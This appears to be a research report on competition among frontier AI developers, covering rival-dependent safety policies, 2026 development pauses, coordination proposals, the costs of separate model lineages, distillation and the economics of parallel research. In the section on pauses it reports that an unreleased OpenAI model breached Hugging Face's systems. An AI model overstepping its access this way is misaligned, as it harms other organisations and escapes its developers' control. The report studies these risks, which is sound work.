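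They first estimated each structure's potential, meaning the citations a scientist could have expected before starting work on it, based on facts such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential structures were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to have teams racing to finish them. They were also finished more than two months faster, and the quality of the structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

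Hill and Stein tested whether high-potential structures were lower in quality because important proteins are harder to solve. Controlling for complexity barely changed their estimates. They also looked at structural-genomics groups, whose scientists have less reason to hurry. These groups have public funding and a mission to cover many kinds of protein, and only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. Quality fell more steeply with potential among the scientists who were competing to publish, whereas difficulty should have affected both groups alike.

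Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers from several sciences, randomly varying how competitive a project appeared. Those who believed a project was very competitive worked faster and made fewer quality checks. Together with the genomics comparison, this is fairly strong evidence that competition itself lowers quality. The evidence is also more relevant than the two-player game to the effect of additional rivals, since the important projects attracted more teams, but it does not separately measure the effect of a third or fourth team.

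Most of the lost quality was recovered in the long run, because other teams solved the same structures again. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work, at about $120,000 per structure, has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. AI developers may not be able to correct rushed work so easily. A poor protein structure does little damage before a better one replaces it, but if a thief steals a poorly guarded model, improving security afterwards doesn't get it back. However, an AI company can earn a great deal in second or third place, so it may have less reason to rush than a biologist who fears losing credit for years of work.

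### Safety policies that depend on rivals

AI companies' own safety rules take competition into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability in an area such as hacking or biological weapons. For "Critical" capability, the more dangerous level, it also requires them during development. But if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

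The clause makes some sense for misuse, because if terrorists can already get the same help from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing them. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model that causes harm on its own initiative, since a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's model safer. The condition on overall risk should stop OpenAI from relaxing its standards in that case, but OpenAI itself judges whether an adjustment meets the condition. The clause also ties OpenAI's standards to the least careful developer of a dangerous model, so each new frontier lineage adds a developer who could trigger it.

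Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had promised to revise its safety framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which rated the Astra model Critical for hacking, still linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version.

Anthropic's policy on pausing development depends on how close its rivals are. Semafor reported in February 2026 that version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Such a lead is harder to keep when there are many competitors, and by November both OpenAI and Google were close behind Anthropic.

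These provisions show that both companies expected competition to increase the disadvantages of caution, but they are not evidence that either company has used its provision to act less safely.

### Pauses among competitors

The companies appear to have acted more cautiously later in 2026. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI suspended research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also stopped reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. The company estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing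 cost of running the models it watched.

In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says this came at "a real competitive cost". The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra and that its new safety requirements slow releases. The delay was not long, since GPT-6.2 Astra was among the leading models by November.

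Anthropic slowed down as well. In a 31 August post, it reported that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It also delayed the base training of new frontier models by six weeks. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic told TechCrunch that it made this decision independently of any security incidents.

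Companies in close competition can therefore pause without a law requiring it, but the known pauses lasted weeks, and most followed a security failure. After its own model attacked another company, OpenAI had reputational and legal reasons to pause as well as safety reasons. Anthropic's six-week delay is the best candidate for restraint that no incident prompted, though only Anthropic's own account supports that description. The pattern roughly fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms hold back when the danger is high enough, but it is less reassuring about dangers that arrive without warning.

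Outsiders cannot easily check how much a company lost by pausing, either. Google's climb up the Intelligence Index that autumn is the kind of gain by a rival that a pausing company fears. But Google had released new models of its own, which could explain the climb, and OpenAI was still ahead of it in late November.

### Requests for common rules

Some of the people who could order a pause asked for rules that would also bind their rivals. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government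 to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing but did not commit signatories to slowing down.

Amodei's essay proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside laboratories, coordinating pace within the industry, and cooperation between countries. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to taking only the first step unilaterally. Hosting evaluators does not by itself slow a laboratory relative to its rivals, so the company committed to the step that depended least on others joining.

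President Trump and leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord relies on self-regulation and sets out four layers of oversight, but does not address the pace of development. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that Trump called it "morally binding", and that it is not legally enforceable. The signatures show that rivals can publicly agree on safety procedures, but they are poor evidence that a signatory would give up a lead to comply with the agreement.

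In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers commit to common capability limits and stay below them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. On 30 November, OpenAI complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. A few hours earlier, Amodei had proposed legislation on the pace of development.

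Perplexity may not give rivals the assurance they want. InfoCom, again drawing on TechCrunch, reports that Pachocki conceded that values are hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its models' progress on the measure, but it used internal code, so outsiders cannot verify the numbers. OpenAI and its rivals would have to take each other's compliance on trust.

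The requests are evidence of competitive pressure, because a company that could slow down without losing ground would have less need for its rivals to follow. They may also be self-interested. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Whether it would do so depends largely on the rule. A ceiling on capability would hold back the leaders while it lasted and let weaker developers catch up, so it might allow more lineages at the frontier without a faster race. A demanding safety demonstration at each new threshold would be harder for a small newcomer than for a company that already has the staff to prepare one. OpenAI proposes both, but its ceiling could change as confidence in safety techniques increases and as human capabilities grow.

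### Rivals who improve one another's safety

Competitors also copy good practice. OpenAI notes in its framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's policy helped shape its criteria for deciding which dangers to track. Anthropic and Meta lose little from this, since a company loses no technical advantage when a rival adopts its reporting format.

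In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Each company opened its models to people who had both the skill to find faults and a commercial interest in finding them, which a laboratory with no rivals could not arrange. But such an exchange needs only two companies, so it is stronger evidence for having a second lineage than for having a sixth. It also depended on both companies' consent. According to Mint, Altman has since called for developers to agree on how to evaluate frontier models and how to probe the safety arguments made for them. Such an agreement could make scrutiny by rivals more regular.

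### Hurrying without a reason to race

Some researchers object that the word "race" describes how AI developers behave but not what is in their interest. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) describes cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Seeing other cities hurry gives a city no good reason to want the biggest horse, and it does not prove that the others would refuse to stop.

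Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make a related argument, mainly about states. They describe the usual case for racing as a game in which a side gets a payoff of 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do, and 0 if only its rival does. With these payoffs, racing is better whatever the rival does. They object that the payoffs leave out much of the danger that racing creates.

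Suppose this danger lowers each side's payoff by 2 points whenever anyone races. Racing alone then yields 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. If the rival races, joining in yields 0 and staying out yields −2. Racing is now the better choice only against a rival who races, as in the example from the two-player experiment. Such a race can continue because each side expects the other to keep racing, even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

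Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not believe in 2025 that a race to AGI was under way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Both judgements are about countries, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could still be competing hard commercially.

Even if the objection is right, an extra lineage could do harm, because a company that wrongly believes it must race may cut its testing short when a new rival comes close. But if mistaken expectations cause much of the haste, trustworthy information about other laboratories' progress and safeguards could reduce it without a cut in the number of laboratories.

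## What one more frontier lineage costs to build and maintain

Even if rival laboratories stopped racing each other, each extra lineage would still need its own chips, engineers and training runs. Based on accounts and stock-market filings that became public in 2026, a developer that keeps pace with the leaders probably spends between $15 billion and $40 billion a year on development. Most of that goes to experiments rather than to training the models it releases. Cheaper approaches exist, but they tend to make the new lineage more like an existing one.

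### Development and serving

A developer uses computing power both to develop models and to run them for customers, but only development is a cost of having another lineage. If a million people leave Claude for a newcomer's model, the newcomer starts paying to answer their questions and Anthropic stops, so the total cost of serving them hardly changes.

*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gives figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which Zitron says the Financial Times verified. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* draws on Anthropic's IPO prospectus. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI spending and progress, has compiled figures for Anthropic and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

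| Developer and period | Computing for research and training | Serving customers | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $10.6 billion | $7.5 billion | Audited accounts, from Zitron |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | Estimates from press reports, by Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | $2.4 billion | Research estimated by Tom's Hardware, serving from the prospectus |
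| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | Stock-exchange documents, from Epoch AI |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | Stock-exchange documents, from Epoch AI |

OpenAI's research figure covers only what it paid Microsoft, and Anthropic's 2026 figure includes its own staff's use of Claude. Epoch AI's two estimates for Anthropic in 2025 add up to $6.8 billion, close to the $7.3 billion that the Wall Street Journal took from the prospectus, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

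Marketing is separate from the costs of building and maintaining a lineage. OpenAI's sales and marketing costs rose from $1.1 billion in 2024 to $5.7 billion in 2025. Some of that money only moves customers from one developer to another. That part is a cost of competition, and a lineage could survive as a backup without it.

### The final run and the experiments before it

The final training run is the one that produces the released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate its cost as

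C × p / (3600 × P × u).

C is the number of calculations in the run, and P is the maximum number one chip can perform per second. The chip achieves only a fraction u of that peak and costs p per hour to rent.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the training of DeepSeek's R1 model at 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. Suppose each chip has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, runs at 25% of that and costs $2.25 an hour, which is roughly the middle of Denain and Wu's ranges. The run then takes 4.5 million chip-hours and costs about $10 million. Epoch AI's guess, which it calls speculative, is that training OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many calculations, which would cost about $100 million at the same prices.

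Developing a model costs far more than its final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which 9.6%, or roughly $480 million, went to final runs. The rest went to experiments at various scales, models that OpenAI never released, synthetic data (training material generated by models), and "derisking runs", the trials that prepare for a final run, which Epoch AI doesn't count as part of it.

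Final runs took 12.3% of research computing costs at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. MiniMax's share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model, and drops to about 12% if its video models are excluded. Three developers are a small sample, but they differ greatly in size, and all of them spent most of their research computing budgets on work other than final runs.

Final training runs probably account for a small share of newer spending too. Zitron believes OpenAI's $10.6 billion in research payments to Microsoft most likely covered training, but if the 2024 share still applied, only about $1 billion went to final runs. At Anthropic, a share between 10% and 20% would mean final runs cost $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion in the first half of 2026. These figures are extrapolations, and the growth of reinforcement learning may have changed the shares.

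### Starting a lineage and keeping it current

A newcomer pays some costs only once, such as recruiting its first team, writing its training software and gathering its first data. Most costs recur every year, because newer models soon overtake any frontier model. Intelligence Index scores rose so fast in autumn 2026 that a reserve model from the summer would have been well behind by November.

Successor models have tended to need more computing. OpenAI historically used about 100 times as much to train each whole-number generation of GPT as it had for the previous one, according to Epoch AI, although GPT-5 broke the pattern. OpenAI's total research and development costs, including staff, rose from $7.8 billion in 2024 to $19.2 billion in 2025.

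Anthropic's spending suggests the lower end of what a frontier lineage costs in 2026. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts Anthropic's computing costs at $18.8 billion for the first nine months, including $9.9 billion in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be $28.7 billion. Research, training and internal use took about two thirds of computing costs in the first half, and the same share of the full year would be about $19 billion. But about $5 billion of the third-quarter total was for expensive short-term capacity. If Anthropic bought this capacity only to serve customers, and did the same in the fourth quarter, the figure for research, training and internal use falls to about $12.5 billion.

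OpenAI's spending suggests the upper end of what a frontier lineage costs. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Research and development accounted for 62% of its payments to Microsoft in 2025. At the same share, it would account for about $31 billion of the 2026 spending.

Staff and data add to these amounts. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year. Its breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 costs leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else besides computing. OpenAI spent $8.6 billion on research and development in 2025, excluding its payments to Microsoft. That would include researchers' pay, data and any computing from other suppliers. Adding the $2.9 billion to Anthropic's computing costs and the $8.6 billion to OpenAI's gives the range of about $15 billion to $40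 billion a year. Both ends mix figures from 2025 and 2026, and the upper one may count some computing twice. Chips and power need no separate entry because the price of rented computing already covers them.

The much larger sums cited in discussions of AI investment are only an upper limit on the cost of lineages. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated worldwide capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, but judged that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier developers. Those developers also use much of their share to serve customers. Anthropic's supply contracts, which Tom's Hardware put at about $800 billion up to 2036, likewise cover both serving customers and developing models.

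A newcomer that needed 18 months at half the leaders' yearly spending would spend between $11 billion and $30 billion before it had a frontier model to sell. Customers may eventually cover the cost. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had used up only about $9.4 billion of what it raised. A lineage that existed mainly as a reserve would have few customers, so a government or patient investors would have to pay nearly all of its costs.

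### How much of the work is repeated

Developers keep most of their experiments secret, so any estimate of how much their research overlaps depends on assumptions. Suppose a second developer spends 15% of its research computing on final runs and 85% on earlier work, in line with Denain and Wu's estimates. The final runs mostly teach a model to do what a rival's model can already do, so 90% of that computing might count as repeated. If 40% to 70% of the earlier work also repeats what another laboratory has tried, roughly 48% to 73% of the total is repeated.

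The range for experiments is a guess, but some evidence suggests that different laboratories' experiments overlap substantially. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months. MiniMax and Z.ai could also learn from the leaders, yet they still used most of their research computing for work other than final runs. Apparently, a laboratory that knows a method works still has to run its own trials to make it work.

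A shortage of chips can push a developer to explore different methods. Epoch AI suggests that laboratories with little computing power have more reason to try risky, unusual ways of saving it, whereas a leader loses more if a risky idea ruins a huge training run. DeepSeek, for example, developed new methods.

If three developers each spent $20 billion a year on research computing, the second and third would together repeat between $19 billion and $29 billion of work a year under these assumptions. The third would probably repeat more than the second, because its work can overlap with that of either rival.

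Some of this repetition is the reason to pay for a second lineage. Training a second base model mostly reproduces the skills of the first, but it also gives the second lineage a chance to have different faults. Two companies that shared one base model would save the cost of the second but lose that chance. Repeated experiments are harder to justify as protection against shared faults, though they may pay for themselves if one laboratory succeeds where another failed.

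### Cheaper routes and what they pass on

A newcomer can avoid some of the cost by learning from existing developers. It can use published methods and hire people who bring knowledge their former employers never published. A small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

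Epoch AI doubts that borrowed methods could make up for having a tenth of a leader's computing power, partly because the leaders borrow too. Borrowing also makes lineages more alike. If every laboratory rewards good answers in the same way, their models may all learn to exploit the same weakness in that method. But each laboratory still trains its own weights on its own selection of data, so other faults can differ.

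Shared suppliers also save money, since Anthropic can rent computing power instead of building every data centre itself. But this makes it depend on companies it competes with. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and, along with Microsoft, sell it computing power, resell Claude and offer rival products. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, has a contract worth up to $120.5 billion to supply Anthropic with Nvidia chips. After early 2027, either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice. SpaceX also rents capacity to Google, so trouble at one supplier could disrupt several lineages.

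Distillation can save more than borrowing methods, but it copies another model's behaviour directly. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it lets a follower approach broad frontier ability with several times less computing. Distillation also requires little material. A developer can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation, which may have yielded 100 billion tokens.

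A distilled model's performance depends on its size. R1 answered 71.5% of questions correctly on GPQA, an advanced science test. DeepSeek's largest distilled version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 62.1%, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 33.8%. Epoch AI also warns that developers may tune distilled models to particular benchmarks, leaving them weaker elsewhere. It adds that a follower probably still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task.

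The cheapest option is to start from another developer's open weights, which removes both the base training and the research behind it. Documented cases from 2025 and 2026 range from a separate lineage to an extension of an existing one:

| Case | How the developer built it | What it saved | What it shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | Own training on 3,800 Nvidia processors | Some experiments, through published methods | Methods, chips and public text |
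| MiniMax's models | Own training, plus Claude's outputs, according to Anthropic | Part of the later training | Some of Claude's behaviour |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models | Alibaba's weights, trained on R1's outputs | Base training and most of the work on reasoning | Faults from Qwen and R1 |
| Cognition's SWE-2.1 | Moonshot's open weights, plus further training | Base training and the research behind it | Faults in Moonshot's base model |

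Independent training need not cost billions of dollars. If Mistral used all 3,800 processors for three months to train Mistral Large 4, at an assumed $4 per processor-hour, the final run cost about $33 million. But the model scores far too low on the Intelligence Index to replace a leading model in demanding work.

A developer can also pick up another lineage's behaviour by accident. Denain and Wu report that the AI testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. They consider this weak evidence of deliberate distillation, because the web now contains a lot of AI-written text. If that is the explanation, a developer that never queries a rival's model may still train on its outputs.

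Partial independence could still be good value. Suppose the first lineage has a 10% chance of failing. A second one built from scratch costs $20 billion a year and fails in 20% of the cases where the first does, while a distilled one costs $5 billion a year and fails in 60% of them. The chance that both lineages fail is 2% if the second is built from scratch and 6% if it is distilled, so the distilled lineage removes half as much risk for a quarter of the money. Spending the remaining $15 billion on three more lineages distilled from the same teacher might reduce the risk very little, because all of them could inherit the same fault.

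A distilled lineage also relies on the leader's models for improvements. The leader can reserve its strongest models for selected customers, leaving the follower to learn from older ones. If a serious fault forced the leader to withdraw its models, the follower would lose its source of new training data just as deployers turned to it for a replacement.

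## When parallel research pays and when it is duplication

Repeating another laboratory's work can be worth the money when nobody knows which method will succeed, because the second attempt may work where the first fails. It adds little if the first is almost certain to work. Economists began to study this choice in the 1950s, when the US Air Force had to decide how many designs for a new weapon to pay for at once. They found that parallel research, in which several projects pursue the same goal at once, is worth most when success is uncertain and early work is cheap. They also found that competing firms tend to start too many projects and to make them too similar.

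### Several prototypes, one finished aircraft

In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a RAND memorandum, Nelson (1959) argued that the Air Force might save money by running several projects through the early, cheaper stages of a programme. The case is clearest when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the whole system. Nelson adds that early work must be able to reduce the uncertainty substantially, because otherwise the Air Force would pay for several prototypes and still have to guess which design to choose.

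Nelson (1961) developed the theory in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development*, and Scherer (2011) reworked its main example in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. In the example, the Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months to build and test, and has a 40% chance of revealing a good design. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing a poor one takes $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes and finish a good design if they reveal one.

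With two prototypes, the chance that both are poor is 0.6², or 36%. The expected cost in millions is therefore 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = 88. The same method gives the other parallel plans:

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month of delay costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
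| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one, because the second often saves the $50 million difference in cost between finishing a poor design and finishing a good one. Building three is best if a month's delay costs $1 million.

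Scherer added the plan in the last row, in which the Air Force starts another prototype only if the previous one was poor. This plan is the cheapest and slowest, and it beats all the parallel plans if a month's delay costs less than about $0.5 million. The case for parallel research therefore depends on urgency as well as uncertainty.

Running trials in batches can be better than running them all at once or one at a time. Scherer considers trials that cost $1,000 each and have a 1% chance of success, where a success would earn $25,000 a year. If all the trials must run in the first year, the most profitable number is 108, which gives a 66% chance of at least one success. If they can run over two years, the best plan allows up to 174 trials but skips the second year's if one of the first year's succeeds. This raises the chance of success to 83% and increases profits substantially. Spreading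 the trials over three or four years adds little more profit.

### The value of one more attempt

How many projects are worth funding depends on what each one adds to the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose a success is worth 10, a second success adds nothing, each project costs 1, and each succeeds independently with probability p. The nth project matters only if all the earlier ones fail and it succeeds, so it adds

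10p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

| Projects | Added by the last one, p = 0.5 | Total value minus costs, p = 0.5 | Added by the last one, p = 0.9 | Total value minus costs, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 9.00 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 5.50 | 0.90 | 7.90 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 5.75 | 0.09 | 6.99 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 5.38 | 0.01 | 6.00 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 0.98 | Almost 0 | 1.00 |

At p = 0.5, three projects are worth funding, because the third adds 1.25 and a fourth would add less than its cost. At p = 0.9, only one project is worth funding. Lower odds do not always justify more projects, though. The best number peaks at four, when p is between roughly 0.2 and 0.3, and below 0.1 even a single project costs more than its expected return.

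Higher stakes justify more attempts. If a success is worth 1,000 instead of 10, nine projects are worth funding at p = 0.5 and three at p = 0.9. Anyone who thinks a breakthrough in AI safety would be worth vastly more than an attempt costs should therefore accept considerable apparent duplication.

### Why too many firms enter

A government that paid for every project in this example could stop at the best number, but firms competing for the prize have no reason to. Suppose each entrant expects an equal share of the prize. With n firms at p = 0.5, each expects to receive 10(1 − 0.5ⁿ)/n, which is 1.11 with nine firms and just under 1 with ten. Nine firms therefore enter, six more than are worth funding. Nine also enter at p = 0.9, eight too many. The extra entrants reduce the net value of the research to about 1, from a possible 5.75 at p = 0.5 and 8 at p = 0.9.

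A ninth firm enters for a share of a prize that another firm would almost certainly have won without it. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, trace this kind of distortion to a difference between public and private aims. Society benefits from the best result regardless of who achieves it, but each competitor wants to be the one who does. In their model of two research teams, this leads both to spend too much on improving their chances of winning.

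*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) lets the number of firms vary. Each firm's spending determines its chance of finishing at any given moment, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. A firm that spends more makes its rivals less likely to win but ignores their loss, so every firm spends too much given the number of firms. Too many firms also enter. If research must reach a certain scale to be efficient, they keep entering until the expected profit is gone.

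Loury's extra firms do bring the first success sooner. If each firm has a steady 20% annual rate of success, one firm takes five years on average to succeed, and with two firms the first success takes two and a half. A fifth firm brings the average down only from 15 months to 12. In Loury's model, each firm also spends less as rivals join, which makes the gain smaller still.

### Wasted effort and shared discoveries

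Loury's result suggests that competitive industries do too much research, but most estimates for the economy as a whole suggest it does too little. Jones and Williams (1998), in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, conclude that optimal research and development is at least two to four times the actual level. Their model includes a "stepping on toes" effect, in which researchers duplicate one another's work, and allows for a "standing on shoulders" effect, in which earlier discoveries make later ones easier.

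In an earlier draft, Jones and Williams (1997) represent duplication by making the output of new ideas proportional to R^λ, where R is research effort. Doubling the effort doubles the output if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. In their survey of earlier studies, they find an average return of about 28% a year when counting only research within an industry, and nearly 100% when also counting research that the industry acquires through its suppliers. Even a cautious 30% is far above the 7% they assume for ordinary investment.

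These estimates suggest that duplication cancels only part of the benefit that research brings to others. But they do not measure duplication separately, and they are averages for commercial research across many industries. They also measure benefits in economic output, so a high return does not show that faster AI progress is desirable if it also raises the risk of catastrophe.

Because firms capture only part of the value they create, an industry can do too little uncertain research while duplicating research that is nearly sure to work. If firms in the example capture 40% of the value of a success, they compete for a prize of 4, and three enter whether p is 0.5 or 0.9. Three is the right number at p = 0.5 but two too many at p = 0.9. If they capture only 25%, one firm enters at p = 0.5, where three would be worth funding, and two enter at p = 0.9, where one would be enough.

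### When projects succeed and fail together

Now suppose that, with probability c, all the projects succeed or fail together, and that otherwise they are independent, as assumed so far. Dasgupta and Maskin use this kind of link between two projects in one of their examples. Each project after the first adds 1 − c times as much as it would if all the projects were fully independent. At p = 0.5 and c = 0.3, a second project adds 1.75 and a third only 0.88, so two are worth funding instead of three. At c = 0.7, the second adds 0.75, so only one project is worth its cost.

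Projects can also differ so much that one is likely to work where another fails. Dasgupta and Maskin note that basic research sometimes has only one right approach, which nobody can identify in advance. If one of two candidates must be right, each has a 50% chance, but trying both guarantees success. The second project is then worth 5, twice as much as an independent one.

Competitors have too little reason to try different methods. In a simple example, a rival is using a popular method with a 50% chance of success. Another team can either copy it, so that both succeed or both fail, or try an unrelated method with a 30% chance. A sole winner gets a prize of 10, and two winners split it. Copying earns the team 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 on average, while the unrelated method earns 0.3 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5) = 2.25. The team therefore copies, which adds nothing to society's chance of success, although the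 unrelated method would have raised that chance by 15 percentage points, worth 1.5.

The team gives up that value because most of the benefit of being different goes to its rival, which then wins the whole prize more often. Dasgupta and Maskin find the same bias in a more general model and conclude that academics also work on projects that are far too similar. This suggests that a market with many AI laboratories may still explore few methods, especially if investors and staff prefer whatever worked last.

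### Other products, lower prices and lessons from rivals

The example leaves out some benefits of a second success. Customers may want different things, so two working products can be worth more than one. Scherer also notes that the value of innovations is very uneven, with the top tenth accounting for between 48% and 93% of profits in various samples. Firms often cannot tell in advance which of their products will be valuable.

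Scherer simulated this by throwing darts at a board with 100 products of very unequal value. A second hit on the same product added nothing. At a cost of $6,000 a throw, someone with perfect aim would stop after 22 throws on average. With random aim, the average net gain was highest at 50 throws, at about $150,000. The results were erratic because they depended so heavily on a few lucky hits, but they show why a field with several distinct successes can support more projects than a field with only one.

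A second seller can also lower prices, but not all of what customers save is a gain to society. Suppose a task costs $2 to serve and its price falls from $5 to $4. Customers who were already buying 100 tasks save $100, but the sellers lose the same $100. If the lower price leads to 20 more tasks, each worth about $4.50 to its buyer, society gains about 20 × $2.50, or $50.

Such benefits matter most in close cases. At p = 0.9, the second project fell short of its cost by only 0.1, so a modest gain from lower prices or greater variety would justify it. The third fell short by 0.91, so it would need a much larger gain.

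Rivals also learn from one another, sometimes just from knowing that something can be done. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a history of the transistor which judged that, by the end of 1947, perhaps 25 organisations could have made one from that knowledge alone. Such learning makes successful research more valuable, but it also makes later projects likely to use the same method.

Laboratories could avoid some duplication by pooling results, but arranging this is costly. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) assumes that two AI laboratories would both gain from sharing computing power, data and discoveries, but that the cost of finding a partner and enforcing an agreement usually stops them. The paper proposes a broker to arrange such deals. Because cooperation would also bring dangerous systems sooner, the broker would charge a fee equal to the added expected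 harm and spend it on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The scheme fails if too much of that research also advances capabilities. Reducing duplication therefore does not necessarily improve safety, because the same resources then produce faster progress.

### Rival routes to the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, shows what pursuing several approaches at once can achieve when delay is extremely harmful. According to Scherer, the authorities initially supported five ways to produce material for a bomb. In May 1942 they expected each to cost about $100 million, or about $500 million in all.

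They had good reason to doubt their favourites. In December 1941, the two leading candidates were gaseous diffusion, which separates the useful form of uranium by pushing a gas through porous barriers, and the centrifuge, which does so by spinning. The centrifuge proved very difficult, and the authorities cancelled its production plant in November 1942. The perceived ranking of the five methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943.

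The authorities continued the other four methods into production. Gaseous diffusion, combined with electromagnetic separation, supplied the uranium for the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The project also completed two bomb designs. The Hiroshima bomb used a gun-like mechanism to fire pieces of uranium together, and the Nagasaki bomb used explosives to compress plutonium.

If the authorities had backed only the two favourites of December 1941, they would have planned to spend $200 million instead of $500 million, and one of the two would have failed. They would also have lacked electromagnetic separation, which eventually worked in combination with gaseous diffusion. If each method had an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that every method failed would have been one in four with two methods and one in 32 with all five.

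The project's methods were partly complements, so it does not fit the fighter example neatly. Stopping every other route as soon as one looked promising would have lost a contribution that turned out to be useful. The project also took place in wartime, when the government was willing to pay heavily for speed. One famous success cannot show how often such portfolios are worth their cost, and Scherer knows of no systematic evidence on how widely organisations use them.

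Many cheaper portfolios narrow faster. In its search for what became nylon, DuPont made 81 related compounds in 1934 and selected only five for further experiments. The American programmes that led to the F-22 and F-35 fighters each considered several designs on paper but built only two full-scale prototypes. These cases are closer to Nelson's advice to make many attempts while each is cheap and few once they become expensive.

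### Known recipes and untested ideas in AI

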